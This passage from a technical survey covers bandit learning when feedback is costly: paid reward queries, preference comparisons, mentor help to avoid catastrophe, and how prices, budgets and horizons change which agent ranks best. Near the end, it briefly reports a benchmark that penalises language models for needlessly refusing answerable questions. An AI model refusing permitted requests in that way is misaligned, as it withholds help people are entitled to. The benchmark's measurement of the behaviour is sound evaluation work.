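2. For every other action, it calculates how far that action's upper end exceeds the leader's lower end, and multiplies the result by √((s + c)/(l + c)). Here c is the action's price, l is the most the agent could plausibly lose by playing it once, and s measures the uncertainty about it and about the action with the highest upper end.
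3. If the highest score is at least λ, it queries either that action or the leader, depending on which has the larger price-weighted interval. Otherwise it commits to the leader.

For any action that can win in step 2, s is at least as large as l, so a higher price lowers the multiplier towards 1. If s is 0.4 and l is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.29 at a price of 0.1 and 1.01 at a price of 10, so the preference for cheap queries is fairly mild in this case.

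The threshold λ serves the same purpose as in Worth-it-Width. After committing, the agent loses at most λ per round, or λT in total, while its losses before that are of order Γ_T(c)/λ², ignoring logarithms. These two totals are of the same order when λ is about (Γ_T(c)/T)^(1/3), which gives total regret of order Γ_T(c)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

For independent actions, no algorithm can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. If all actions are equally good, an agent loses only its fees. If those fees average much less than C/Δ², where C is the sum of the prices, the agent queries some action too rarely to detect an increase of Δ in its mean. With that increase, the agent loses an amount of order ΔT. Setting Δ = (C/T)^(1/3) makes the two losses equal and gives a lower bound of order C^(1/3)·T^(2/3). A separate argument covers the case where one action accounts for at least a quarter of the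 total price.

This proof works for two or more actions and shows how the hardest gap depends on the number of actions. With ten actions at a price of 1 each and 10,000 rounds, that gap is about 0.1 instead of 0.046.

Schur and colleagues compare their bound with one of order (c_max)^(1/3)·K^(2/3)·T^(2/3), which they attribute to Tucker and colleagues, where c_max is the highest price and K is the number of actions. By that comparison, their bound improves the dependence on K from K^(2/3) to K^(1/3), or from 100 to 10 for 1,000 actions. But Fixed-N's regret already grows like K^(1/3), up to logarithms, with the optimistic algorithm from the 2023 tests, because the regret grows with A^(2/3) and A grows like √K for that algorithm. The new bound improves more clearly on earlier work by depending on the sum of the prices and having a matching lower bound.

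Schur and colleagues leave open whether Γ_T(c) is the right measure for correlated actions. At high values of v, its definition includes only the expensive actions, so Γ_T(c) is the same whether or not an agent could learn nearly everything about an expensive action from a cheap one.

### Regret on easier problems

C3-GP's guarantee covers the hardest gaps between actions, whereas the guarantee for GP-C-LUCB, a second algorithm by Schur and colleagues, improves when the gaps are large. GP-C-LUCB compares the leading action with whichever other action has the highest upper confidence bound. It queries the more uncertain of the two and commits when the plausible gap between them falls to a preset threshold.

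The difficulty of each action now depends on its gap Δ and price c. An inferior action contributes (Δ + c)/Δ², since the agent needs about 1/Δ² queries and each query loses Δ in reward and incurs the fee c. The best action contributes c/Δ_min², where Δ_min is the smallest gap, because the agent must also pay for queries to confirm that this action is best.

For the chatbot with a gap of 0.2 and a price of 1, the two contributions are 30 and 25, which total 55, compared with 5 if feedback were free. Schur and colleagues prove that for independent actions with Gaussian noise of variance σ², the regret of any agent that does reasonably well on every problem eventually grows at least as fast as the total for that problem multiplied by 2σ² ln T. GP-C-LUCB matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

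If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the lower bound is 27.5·ln T. Making the horizon ten times as long adds 63 to this bound, whereas it multiplies regret by 4.6 under the worst-case rate. GP-C-LUCB's guarantee applies only if the game is long enough for the smallest gap to exceed the threshold. In shorter games, that gap may not be worth detecting.

In the main experiments, Schur and colleagues used 50 actions, 2,000 rounds and 30 runs, and drew the rewards from a Gaussian process. Query prices were either all 1 or varied randomly. Both new algorithms had lower cost-inclusive regret than Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width at every horizon tested. As actions were added, the new algorithms' regret rose only slightly, while Worth-it-Width's rose rapidly, as one would expect, since it learns about each action separately.

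C3-GP's regret stayed almost constant as the highest price rose, while the other methods' regret increased. One of the two test settings strongly favours C3-GP because the agent knows the rewards of the expensive actions almost exactly before the game starts, and querying the other actions costs almost nothing. The older algorithms were also at a disadvantage because they take only a single price as input, so Schur and colleagues gave them the highest one.

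Both new algorithms also did better on a problem built from power-plant data, with 16 actions and prices between 1 and 5. The comparisons did not include Delta Max Regret or the mind-changing heuristic, which were the strongest methods in the 2023 tests with two actions.

### When rewards may or may not come from an opponent

An agent that makes all its queries at the start is vulnerable if rewards change later, but continuing to query wastes money if they don't. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* gives the first algorithm for paid observations with good guarantees in both cases. It uses the more permissive oracle, which lets the agent buy the reward of any action, including those it didn't play.

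The algorithm favours actions with low estimated losses but penalises concentrating on one action. Let β be the weight of this penalty and γ the expected fees in a round. Noise in the estimates adds about z/(βγ) to regret, where z is large when the agent spreads its choices and near zero when it almost always plays the same action. Adding the fees gives z/(βγ) + γ, which is smallest at γ = √(z/β), so the algorithm sets its spending close to this level.

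If the rewards come from fixed distributions, the agent settles on one action, z shrinks, and the agent buys fewer observations. If an opponent then makes that action perform badly, the agent spreads its choices again and buys more, without having to decide which kind of problem it faces.

Against an opponent, cost-inclusive regret grows at the same rate as for the 2014 algorithm. With fixed distributions and one best action, it is of order

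max(c, 1)·K·ln K·ln T/Δ_min².

This second bound treats every action as if it had the smallest gap. For example, suppose each query has a price of 1 and nine of ten actions are inferior, one by a gap of 0.05 and eight by 0.5. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 4,000, while Schur and colleagues' measure gives 868, even though their agent can query only the action it plays. Being able to query other actions saves little here because the price exceeds every gap.

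Baudry and colleagues extend the approach to a finite set of contexts with d features, where each action's loss is a weighted sum of the features. Regret against an opponent is then of order (cKd)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate in these quantities. If each of d equally likely contexts is a separate bandit problem lasting T/d rounds, the total regret is d·(cK)^(1/3)·(T/d)^(2/3), which is the same expression.

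The two algorithms, Agg-SPB and CE-SPB, have guarantees that differ mainly when the distributions are fixed. Agg-SPB observes every action with the same probability in every context, based on an average over contexts. Its regret bound grows like ln T but also contains 1/μ², where μ is the probability of the rarest context. CE-SPB sets a separate probability for each action and context, which removes μ from the bound but raises the growth rate to (ln T)³.

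Over 10,000 rounds, CE-SPB's two extra logarithms multiply its bound by about 85. With ten equally likely contexts, Agg-SPB's factor of 1/μ² is 100, so the bounds are similar. If one context comes up once in 1,000 rounds, that factor is a million. Both algorithms need to know the exact distribution of contexts in advance. Baudry and colleagues leave open whether one algorithm can combine a bound that grows like ln T with CE-SPB's tolerance of rare contexts.

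## Joint bounds when the agent queries comparisons or a mentor, 2023 to 2026

Someone who struggles to score a chatbot's reply may still find it easy to pick the better of two replies or to write a good one. From 2023, researchers proved joint bounds on regret and the number of queries for agents that learn from such comparisons or examples.

### Asking only when more than one action could be best

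*Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that sees a context in each round, possibly chosen by an opponent, and plays two actions. If the agent queries, an expert picks the better action, with some random error. In one version of the model, the expert picks the first action with probability (1 + r)/2, where r is the first action's mean reward minus the second's. For the chatbot's two reply styles, with mean ratings of 0.7 and 0.5, the expert picks the better style 60 per cent of the time. Each query therefore gives the agent one noisy bit. Both actions count towards regret, so playing the best action alongside one that is 0.2 worse adds 0.2, and playing two actions that are each 0.2 worse adds 0.4.

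The agent starts with a class of functions that could describe the expert's preferences, and the true function must be among them. Preferences must also be consistent, so an expert who prefers A to B and B to C has to prefer A to C. In each round:

1. The agent keeps every function that roughly agrees with its own past predictions on the comparisons it has requested.
2. For each remaining function, it works out which action would be best in the current context. These actions are the candidates.
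3. If there is only one candidate, it plays that action twice and doesn't query.
4. If there are several, it draws two of them at random, plays both and asks the expert to compare them.

The true function very probably stays in the set, so when there is only one candidate, it is the best action and playing it adds no regret. All the regret therefore comes from rounds with a query. Under Efroni and colleagues' confidence-budget matching, by contrast, the agent can also lose reward in rounds without a query, since it may stop asking before it has found the best action. The new rule also ignores uncertainty that can't affect the choice, so the agent doesn't ask when it is certain which reply is best but doesn't know by how much.

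Suppose that the best action in every context beats each alternative by at least Δ. Let d be the eluder dimension of the class, roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which the earlier results never settle the next one. It is small for linear functions of a few features, for example. Ignoring logarithms and powers of the number of actions, Sekhari and colleagues prove that

plain regret ≤ min(√T, d/Δ) and queries ≤ min(T, d²/Δ²).

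The agent doesn't need to know Δ. For d = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the two expressions give:

| Gap (Δ) | Plain regret | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10,000 |

Queries grow faster than regret as the gap shrinks, because the agent needs more comparisons but loses less on each. These figures show only how the bounds scale. The full query bound contains a factor of 3,136K³ for K actions, so it exceeds 600,000 for two actions and a gap of 0.2.

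The proof starts from the fact that if two candidates remain, some functions in the set must disagree by at least Δ about a pair of candidates. Disagreements that large can occur in only about d/Δ² of the comparisons. The bound contains d² rather than d because of a safeguard in step 4. The agent first draws candidates with equal probability, but starts to favour the better-looking ones if its estimated regret reaches the order of √(KT). If that happens, T is at most of order d²/Δ², so the agent could query in every round and still satisfy the bound. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that a better analysis could reduce the dependence on d.

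This rule handles near ties poorly. If the gap is at most ε in n of the rounds, the regret bound gains a term of order n and the query bound gains one of order n²/K. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, about 140 near ties make the query bound as large as T. That is only 1.4 per cent of rounds, and a chatbot might easily meet more. Tucker and colleagues' Worth-it-Width commits when the remaining gap is too small to matter, but this agent has no such threshold, so it would keep asking about two equally good replies for the whole game.

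### How many queries a regret guarantee requires

An agent can make fewer queries if it accepts more regret. Sekhari and colleagues prove a limit on this exchange. If an algorithm's expected regret is at most of order √K·T^(1−β) on every problem, then on some problem it makes at least on the order of T^(2β) queries on average. With constants dropped, two actions and 10,000 rounds give:

| β | Worst-case regret | Queries on some problem | Regret in the example | Queries in the example |
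|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | √K·T^(1/2) | T | 141 | 10,000 |
| 1/3 | √K·T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) | 656 | 464 |
| 1/4 | √K·T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 1,414 | 100 |

With β = 1/2, the algorithm has the best possible worst-case regret, but on at least one problem it has to query in a constant fraction of rounds. With β = 1/4, the required number of queries grows only like √T. In the example, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/4 multiplies regret by ten and divides the number of queries by a hundred. With β = 1/3, regret and queries grow at the same rate, as they do for an agent that minimises cost-inclusive regret at a fixed price.

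The budget bound for adversarial bandits, T√(K/m), contains the same trade-off, since setting it equal to √K·T^(1−β) gives m = T^(2β).

Comparisons can't improve on that rate because an agent with access to rewards can simulate them. When a comparison algorithm proposes two actions, the agent plays them in successive rounds, queries both rewards and declares the action with the higher reward the winner, breaking ties with a coin toss. For rewards of 0 or 1, the first action wins with probability (1 + r)/2, as in the expert model above. Two reward queries therefore provide at least as much information as one comparison, so any lower bound for reward queries also applies to comparisons.

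The lower bound for reward queries uses the same argument as those for budgets and prices. The agent needs on the order of 1/Δ² queries of each inferior action to rule out that the action is the best. Setting Δ to a multiple of √K·T^(−β) then gives a total on the order of T^(2β) queries.

The constants are so small that, if regret is at most √K·T^(1−β) exactly, the proof guarantees only one or two queries for β = 1/2, two actions and 10,000 rounds. For β = 1/4, the proof applies only to games of nearly 80 million rounds or more. A companion result covers algorithms whose regret on each problem eventually grows more slowly than any power of T. For any fixed gap Δ, such an algorithm must make at least on the order of K/Δ² queries on some problem once the game is long enough, which matches the upper bound's dependence on Δ.

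### Learning to do better than the expert

Sekhari and colleagues extend the method to imitation learning, in which an agent in an MDP learns from an expert. The agent's regret is the difference between the expert's return and its own. Each episode has H steps, and the agent runs a separate copy of the bandit algorithm for each step. When the agent queries, the expert judges which of two actions would lead to more reward if the expert took over right after it. Whether or not it queries, the agent takes one of the two actions at random.

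The regret and query bounds are H times the bandit bounds, except that a non-negative term is subtracted from the regret bound. This term is the sum, over the states the agent visits, of how much more reward the expert would get by taking the best action there instead of following their usual policy.

Suppose a delivery robot's human expert always takes the stairs, for a return of 0.6, but would recognise that the lift leads to 0.8. A robot that copies the expert also gets 0.6, but one that asks for comparisons can learn to take the lift. Over 1,000 episodes, its total return exceeds the expert's by 200, minus whatever it loses while learning. The DAgger algorithm, which asks for the expert's action, is not guaranteed to do better than the expert. Earlier algorithms with such a guarantee required both the expert's actions and the rewards.

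This advantage depends on experts who can recognise a better action than the one they would take. If they always prefer their own choice, the agent cannot learn a better one from their comparisons. Sekhari and colleagues report no experiments and leave practical implementations to future work.

### When the most informative actions are costly

The agent above compares only actions that could be best, but in some problems an agent learns fastest from actions it already knows to be bad. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs problems in which finding the best action in as few queries as possible conflicts with keeping regret low. The agent sees the reward in every round, so every action counts as a query. Query complexity is the number of rounds the best algorithm needs to name a best or nearly best action with a required probability.

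Their first construction has no noise. The actions are the nodes of a binary tree with d + 1 levels, and one of the 2^d leaves pays 1, while the other leaves pay 0. The nodes on the path from the root to the best leaf also pay 0, apart from the root itself. The root and all the remaining nodes pay 1 − Δ. The agent can find the best leaf by following the trail of zeros:

1. It plays the left child of the root. A reward of 0 means that this node is on the path, and a reward of 1 − Δ means that its sibling is.
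2. It moves to whichever node is on the path and plays that node's left child.
3. It repeats this until it has identified a leaf, which takes d plays in all.

No algorithm can guarantee finding the leaf in fewer than d plays, because each reward has only two possible values and there are 2^d leaves to distinguish. For any algorithm that is certain to find the leaf, there is some problem on which it receives a reward of 0 at least d times and so loses at least d.

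With d = 10 and Δ = 0.001, the tree has 2,047 actions. An agent that always finds the best leaf loses at least 10 on some problem. An agent that keeps playing the root loses 0.1 over 100 rounds and takes 10,000 rounds to lose 10. In a long enough game, searching leads to a smaller total loss, because an agent that has found the best leaf loses nothing afterwards.

The second construction adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the version used for the final proof, two good actions have means of 1 and 1 − 4ε². A third action has a mean of either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε, and an agent that learns which one it is can identify the better of the two good actions. If ε is 0.01, the good actions have means of 1 and 0.9996, and the third has a mean of 0.51 or 0.49.

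The agent has to play the third action about 4,500 times to have a 75 per cent chance of identifying the better action. It loses about 0.5 each time, or 2,300 in total. An agent that picks a good action blindly loses at most 1.8 over the same period. An agent that compares the two good actions directly needs about 11 million rounds and also loses about 2,300, because the number 4ε² makes the losses from the two methods equal.

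Brukhim and colleagues show that problems of this kind have a query complexity between N and 80N, where N grows like 1/ε². Any algorithm that finds the best action within T rounds with a 75 per cent chance of success has an expected regret of at least N/128 on one of them. When T is much smaller than N², this is more than the regret of order √T that an ordinary bandit algorithm achieves on the same problems if it ignores the third action. For larger T, the result doesn't rule out an algorithm that finds the best action and also keeps its regret to order √T. The result resembles the theorem by Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz that Krueger and colleagues cite, which relates regret during learning to the quality of the final recommendation.

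The conflict arises because the agent must play an action to see its reward. If it had the oracle from bandits with paid observations, it could play the root of the tree while buying observations of the other nodes.

A problem that takes few queries can also require a great deal of computation. In another problem by Brukhim and colleagues, two queries are enough to identify the best action. The first reward encodes a logical formula. If the formula has a solution, the agent has to find it to know which action to query next, and that action's reward reveals which action is best. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no algorithm can find a solution in a reasonable time for every formula that has one.

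### A mentor who shows what to do

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study irreparable mistakes, such as crashing a robotic vehicle, whereas in a bandit problem the agent can make up for a bad action by doing better later. In each round, the agent sees an input and either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. If the agent asks, it gets the payoff of that action.

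Each round's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The agent never sees this payoff. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole game, and regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the agent's.

Plaut and colleagues require this regret to shrink to zero as the horizon grows. The usual requirement, that the average loss per round should shrink, would be too weak. An agent that runs a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe in each of 100 rounds out of 10,000 has an average risk of only 0.0005 per round, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is 0.6 per cent.

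An agent can query a mentor before it acts. The query reveals the right action for one input, or at least the mentor's choice, and makes that round as safe as if the mentor had acted. A reward query, by contrast, reveals how good an action was only after the agent has taken it. Even in the comparison model, the agent plays both actions when it asks.

### When asking rarely is bound to fail

To reuse a mentor's answer on a different input, the agent needs some connection between the two inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that if the agent uses the mentor's action for input x′ on input x, the payoff differs from that of the mentor's action for x by at most L times the distance between the inputs. The agent doesn't need to know the constant L.

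This assumption isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that worst-case regret approaches 1 for any algorithm whose number of queries grows more slowly than T. On some problems, such an agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe.

Their proof divides the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections, each with its own safe action. The other action is slightly risky in the middle of the section and becomes safe towards the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from a query in one, so if there are many more sections than queries, it has to guess in most of them.

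With a million rounds, 1,000 queries, about 31,600 sections and L = 1, the agent guesses wrong in about 484,000 rounds. The average risk per wrong guess is 0.0000079, but together the wrong guesses leave the agent with about a 2 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The mentor's behaviour in this example becomes more complicated as the game gets longer. Plaut and colleagues obtain a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn in an ordinary online problem without catastrophes. Either of two conditions is sufficient:

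- The class has finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different patterns of actions it can produce, and the inputs are "smooth", meaning that an opponent chooses a distribution for each input but can't concentrate it too heavily on any small region.
- The class has finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, in which case an opponent may choose the exact inputs.

For example, the mentor might pass every message whose risk score is below a fixed cutoff. This class of policies satisfies the first condition if the scores are smooth, but it fails the second because an opponent can keep choosing scores in the range the agent is still unsure about.

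### Random checks and unfamiliar inputs

Plaut and colleagues' algorithm keeps a finite list of policies that approximates the whole class and gives each policy a weight. For inputs with n numerical features and an accuracy setting ε, each round goes as follows:

1. With probability 1/√(εT), the agent asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks up the action that policy recommends.
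3. It checks how close the current input is to earlier unfamiliar inputs for which the mentor chose that action. If none is within ε^(1/n), it asks the mentor. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

The random checks, which resemble the coin flips in label-efficient prediction, limit the number of mistakes. The queries about unfamiliar inputs limit the harm from each mistake, since the agent acts alone only if the mentor chose the same action for a similar input. Other methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs could replace the distance check.

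With one feature and a million rounds, the recommended ε is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of at most 0.0001 if L = 1, so its regret is about 0.01. It makes about 100,000 random checks and at most about 10,000 queries about unfamiliar inputs. Most of its queries are therefore random checks, which help it learn the policy.

In general, regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithms and factors that depend on the class and the range of inputs. With those factors dropped, the rates give:

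| Features (n) | Regret | Queries | Regret over a million rounds | Share of rounds with a query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | T^(5/6) | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | T^(−1/5) | T^(9/10) | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | T^(41/42) | 0.52 | 72% |

Both rates meet the formal goals for any number of features, but the guarantee is weak with ten, because halving the share of rounds with a query would take 2^42 (about 4.4 trillion) times as many rounds. Computation is also an obstacle because, with ε = 0.0001, the list can contain up to 410,000 policies for a class of VC dimension 1 and about 7 × 10^16 for one of dimension 3.

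The regret bound also holds if the agent adds its payoffs instead of multiplying them. Total regret then goes to zero, as does the share of rounds in which the agent queries. No algorithm can achieve this with reward queries, because worst-case regret then grows at least like √T even if the agent queries in every round. The difference comes from the noiseless answers, the link between similar inputs, and the agent losing nothing relative to the mentor in rounds when it asks.

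### High reward in a world without resets

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) requires the agent to earn a high reward as well as stay safe, because a vehicle that never moves avoids crashes but isn't useful. The agent acts in an MDP that never resets, may have infinitely many states and may contain irreversible actions.

In the "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent without help can't tell which is which until it has chosen. If it chooses wrongly, querying the reward only confirms the mistake. Asking the mentor once, before the first action, avoids the problem.

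Plaut and colleagues define regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state, letting each follow its own path, and comparing their total rewards. Some earlier work instead compares the agent with a reference policy in the states that the agent reaches. By that measure, an agent in Hell performs perfectly, because every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues treat regret and the number of queries as separate objectives, as in a joint bound.

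They reach their result in three steps:

1. They take an algorithm that learns from feedback in every round, in a setting without catastrophes, and convert it into one that learns only from queries.
2. They add queries about unfamiliar inputs, which produces an algorithm that avoids catastrophe. This generalises the 2024 method, which used one particular learning algorithm.
3. They prove that any algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in these MDPs.

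The third step requires no change to the algorithm. It relies on the guarantee covering every problem that satisfies the assumptions, because avoiding catastrophe in one MDP wouldn't ensure a high reward there.

Under local generalization and the usual conditions for online learning, both regret and the number of mentor queries grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T. The regret bound grows as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where n is the dimension of the state space. This is T^(3/4) in one dimension and T^(21/22) in ten. In ten dimensions, halving the bound on average regret per round takes about four million times as many rounds.

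The guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor, so an agent with a mediocre mentor may remain mediocre. An earlier method by Kosoy (2019) can approach the best possible reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. However, it assumes finitely many states and finitely many hypotheses about the environment, and its regret bound grows in proportion to the number of states.

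## The same agents scored under all three formulations

Some queries prevent harm, as asking a mentor can, while others only reveal how good an action was. Changing only the scoring rule, with the same problem, oracle and agents, helps show how much the rule matters.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions over 10,000 rounds. One action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55, the other gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.45, and otherwise the reward is 0. Each of four agents alternates between the actions for n rounds, querying every reward, then commits to the action with the higher average reward, breaking ties at random. The agents differ only in n, which is 0, 100, 400 or 1,600. Querying first does not put them at a disadvantage, because any agent has a counterpart that makes all its queries first and has the same expected regret. The figures that follow are an original calculation,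 not results from a published experiment.

In the first n rounds, the agent plays the worse action n/2 times and loses 0.1 each time. It then commits to the worse action with a probability of about Φ(−√n/10), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −√n/10. Expected plain regret is therefore about

0.05n + 0.1·(10,000 − n)·Φ(−√n/10).

With 400 queries, the agent loses 20 while it learns and another 22 on average because it has a 2.3 per cent chance of committing to the wrong action. The last three columns of the table add query fees at three prices:

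| Queries (n) | Chance of a wrong choice | Plain regret | Price 0.1 | Price 1 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 100 | 15.9% | 162 | 172 | 262 | 562 |
| 400 | 2.3% | 42 | 82 | 442 | 1,642 |
| 1,600 | 0.003% | 80 | 240 | 1,680 | 6,480 |

The 1,600-query agent almost never commits to the wrong action, but it plays the worse action 800 times before it commits.

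### Three rules, different winners

Under cost-inclusive regret, the 400-query agent wins at a price of 0.1 per query, the 100-query agent at 1, and the agent that never queries at 4. Excluding query charges, going from 100 queries to 400 lowers regret by 120, or 0.40 per extra query, so the extra queries are worthwhile only at prices below 0.40. The first 100 queries lower regret by 3.38 each, so the 100-query agent wins at any price between 0.40 and 3.38.

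These results also depend on which agents are tested. At a price of 4, an agent that made 20 queries would score about 408 and beat the one that never queries. An evaluator who tested only the original four agents could wrongly conclude that querying isn't worth the price.

With a hard budget of 400 queries, the 400-query agent wins because only plain regret counts. The 100-query agent gets no credit for the 300 queries it saved. The evaluator can either disqualify the 1,600-query agent, leaving it with no score, or make it commit when its queries run out, in which case it behaves exactly like the 400-query agent and ties for first place.

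Reporting regret and queries separately rules out only the 1,600-query agent, because the 400-query agent has lower regret and makes fewer queries. Among the other three, lower regret comes with more queries, so reporting both measures doesn't determine which is best overall.

### An agent that no price selects

A fifth agent that makes 200 queries and has a regret of 130 would be undominated, because none of the first four has both fewer queries and less regret. But no price per query would give it the lowest total of regret and query charges. It beats the 400-query agent only at prices above 0.44, since it has 88 more regret and makes 200 fewer queries, and it beats the 100-query agent only at prices below 0.32.

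This is because choosing at random between two of the other agents does better. Suppose an agent decides before the first round to behave like the 100-query agent with probability 2/3 and like the 400-query agent with probability 1/3. It makes 200 queries on average and has an expected regret of 122. At every price, its expected score is 8 better than the fifth agent's, and the better of the two agents it chooses between scores at least as well as it does.

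If a budget limits the average number of queries to 200, the lottery is allowed and beats the fifth agent. A hard budget of 200 rules out the lottery, which makes 400 queries in a third of its runs. The fifth agent then wins, with a regret of 130 against 162 for the 100-query agent. In the worst-case analysis by Efroni and colleagues, letting agents exceed a budget in some runs improves regret by at most a constant factor. On a particular problem, though, it can change which agent wins.

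Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, discuss the same limitation for systems built from language models: adding up errors and costs at fixed prices can miss some undominated systems if the curve of best trade-offs is not convex. They expect few nonconvex stretches in practice, because an operator can send each question to one of two models at random and get any average error and cost on the line between them. That works for a service that answers thousands of questions, but someone with a budget of 200 labels for a single project can't use a random choice that sometimes requires 400.

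Among agents that alternate and then commit, each further query lowers regret by less than the one before, so a lottery between two such agents never beats the single agent that makes the same average number of queries. The agent of this type that makes 200 queries has a regret of 87 and scores best at prices between 0.23 and 0.75. The fifth agent was undominated only because the comparison did not include this better agent.

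The lottery also shows when a budget and a price are interchangeable. At a price of 0.40 per query, the 100-query and 400-query agents tie, and so does any lottery between them. With the original four agents and an average budget of 200, allowing one more query would lower regret by 0.40, which economists call the budget's shadow price. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang et al., 2026) uses this equivalence to score language models that sometimes refuse questions they could have answered. It treats each needless refusal as using one unit of a shared budget for follow-up help, and uses linear programming to convert the budget into a fixed penalty per refusal. The conversion works only if options can be mixed in any proportion, so it doesn't apply to the hard budget of 200.

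### Stopping early, using the allowance, saving on easy problems

When each query carries a charge, an agent scores better if it stops once further answers would reduce its lost reward by less than they add in charges. At a charge of 1 per query, going from 100 queries to 400 adds 300 in charges and reduces lost reward by only 120.

Under a hard budget, an agent improves its score by using its queries wherever they lower regret. Once it has committed to an action, it can keep querying that action until the budget runs out without changing its score.

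An agent that fixes n in advance can't save queries on easy problems. Suppose the success rates are 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.55 and 0.45. The 100-query agent now has a regret of about 20 and the 400-query agent about 80, so the 100-query agent is better on both measures. A good agent would use the answers to its queries to work out how easy the problem is.

Merlis and colleagues designed an algorithm called BuFALU to do this. In each round t:

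1. It computes a confidence interval for each action, extending √(3 ln t/(2m)) on either side of the average of the m rewards it has seen for that action.
2. The action with the highest lower end becomes the leader. Of the remaining actions, the one with the highest upper end becomes the rival.
3. If the rival's upper end is no higher than the leader's lower end, the agent plays the leader and doesn't query.
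4. Otherwise, it looks at whichever of the two has the wider interval. If that action's upper end exceeds the leader's lower end by more than a tolerance ε(t), the agent plays the action and queries it. If not, it plays the leader without a query.

When there is a single best action, its interval eventually separates from the others and the queries stop. The agent queries each inferior action at most 24 ln T/Δ² times, plus a small constant, where Δ is that action's gap. When two actions tie for best, their intervals can't reliably separate, and only the tolerance limits the queries. Merlis and colleagues prove that some of this extra querying is unavoidable for most standard families of reward distributions, where an agent that does reasonably well on every problem needs more than order ln T queries of at least one of the tied actions.

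Merlis and colleagues tested BuFALU over 100,000 rounds on a problem where one action always paid 1 and the other always paid 0. It made about 1/150 as many queries as the other agents in the test and had four times their regret. BuFALU would therefore rank last under a budget large enough for all the agents, but first at any price above 0.0025 per query. If regret and query count were reported separately, neither BuFALU nor the other agents would be better on both. When the researchers added a second action that always paid 1, BuFALU used its whole query allowance and performed like the others.

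This problem is extremely easy because it has no noise and the largest possible gap. On the problem with success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, BuFALU would need about 5,600 observations of each action to separate its intervals, more than 10,000 rounds allow. With a tolerance of zero, it would query in every round, play each action about equally often, and lose about 500, as much as an agent that guesses.

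### Units and horizons

The effect of a query price depends on the scale of the rewards. If each success in the two-action problem gave a reward of 100 instead of 1, a price of 1 would be equivalent to the old price of 0.01, and the 400-query agent would win instead of the 100-query agent.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) sets the query penalty in units of the task's reward. In its benchmark, YRC-Bench, a novice agent decides at every step whether to act or hand control to an expert. Each step under the expert's control reduces the novice's return by α times the expert's average reward per action, where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1, a novice that always hands over control earns about zero.

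This rule adjusts for the scale of the rewards but not for a constant added to all of them. In the two-action problem, an expert who always plays the better action earns 0.55 per round, so setting α to 0.5 gives a price of 0.275, and the 400-query agent wins. Adding 1 to every reward would leave the gap between the actions and all the regrets unchanged, but it would raise the price to 0.775, and the 100-query agent would win.

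The horizon also changes the ranking, since a longer game leaves more rounds in which to use an answer. The table shows which of the original four agents wins at each horizon and price:

| Horizon | Price 0.1 | Price 1 | Price 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 queries | 0 queries | 0 queries |
| 10,000 | 400 queries | 100 queries | 0 queries |
| 100,000 | 1,600 queries | 400 queries | 400 queries |

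The number of rounds also changes how the agents compare when regret and query count are reported separately. Over 1,000 rounds, the 400-query agent is dominated by the 100-query agent, which has a regret of 19 rather than 21. Over 100,000 rounds, the 1,600-query agent has the lowest regret, so no other agent dominates it. An evaluator who tests agents over only 1,000 rounds because human ratings are expensive may therefore choose one that makes too few queries for a deployment of 100,000 rounds.

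### A price on checking that nothing has changed

Suppose an agent makes 400 queries, commits, and then queries once every 100 rounds in case the rewards have changed. If they never change, its 96 extra queries can only make its score worse. When each query adds 1 to the score, it scores 538, while an agent that stops querying after it commits scores 442. The agent that stops querying also dominates under two-number reporting.

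Now suppose the better action stops giving any reward after round 5,000, while the other still gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.45. An agent that sticks with the failed action and never checks loses 0.45 in each of the remaining 5,000 rounds, or 2,250 in total. An agent that switches after ten checks in a row find no reward loses at most 450 before switching, and is charged 1 for each of its 96 checks. False alarms are rare, since the better action has a 0.03 per cent chance of giving no reward on ten checks in a row while it is working normally.

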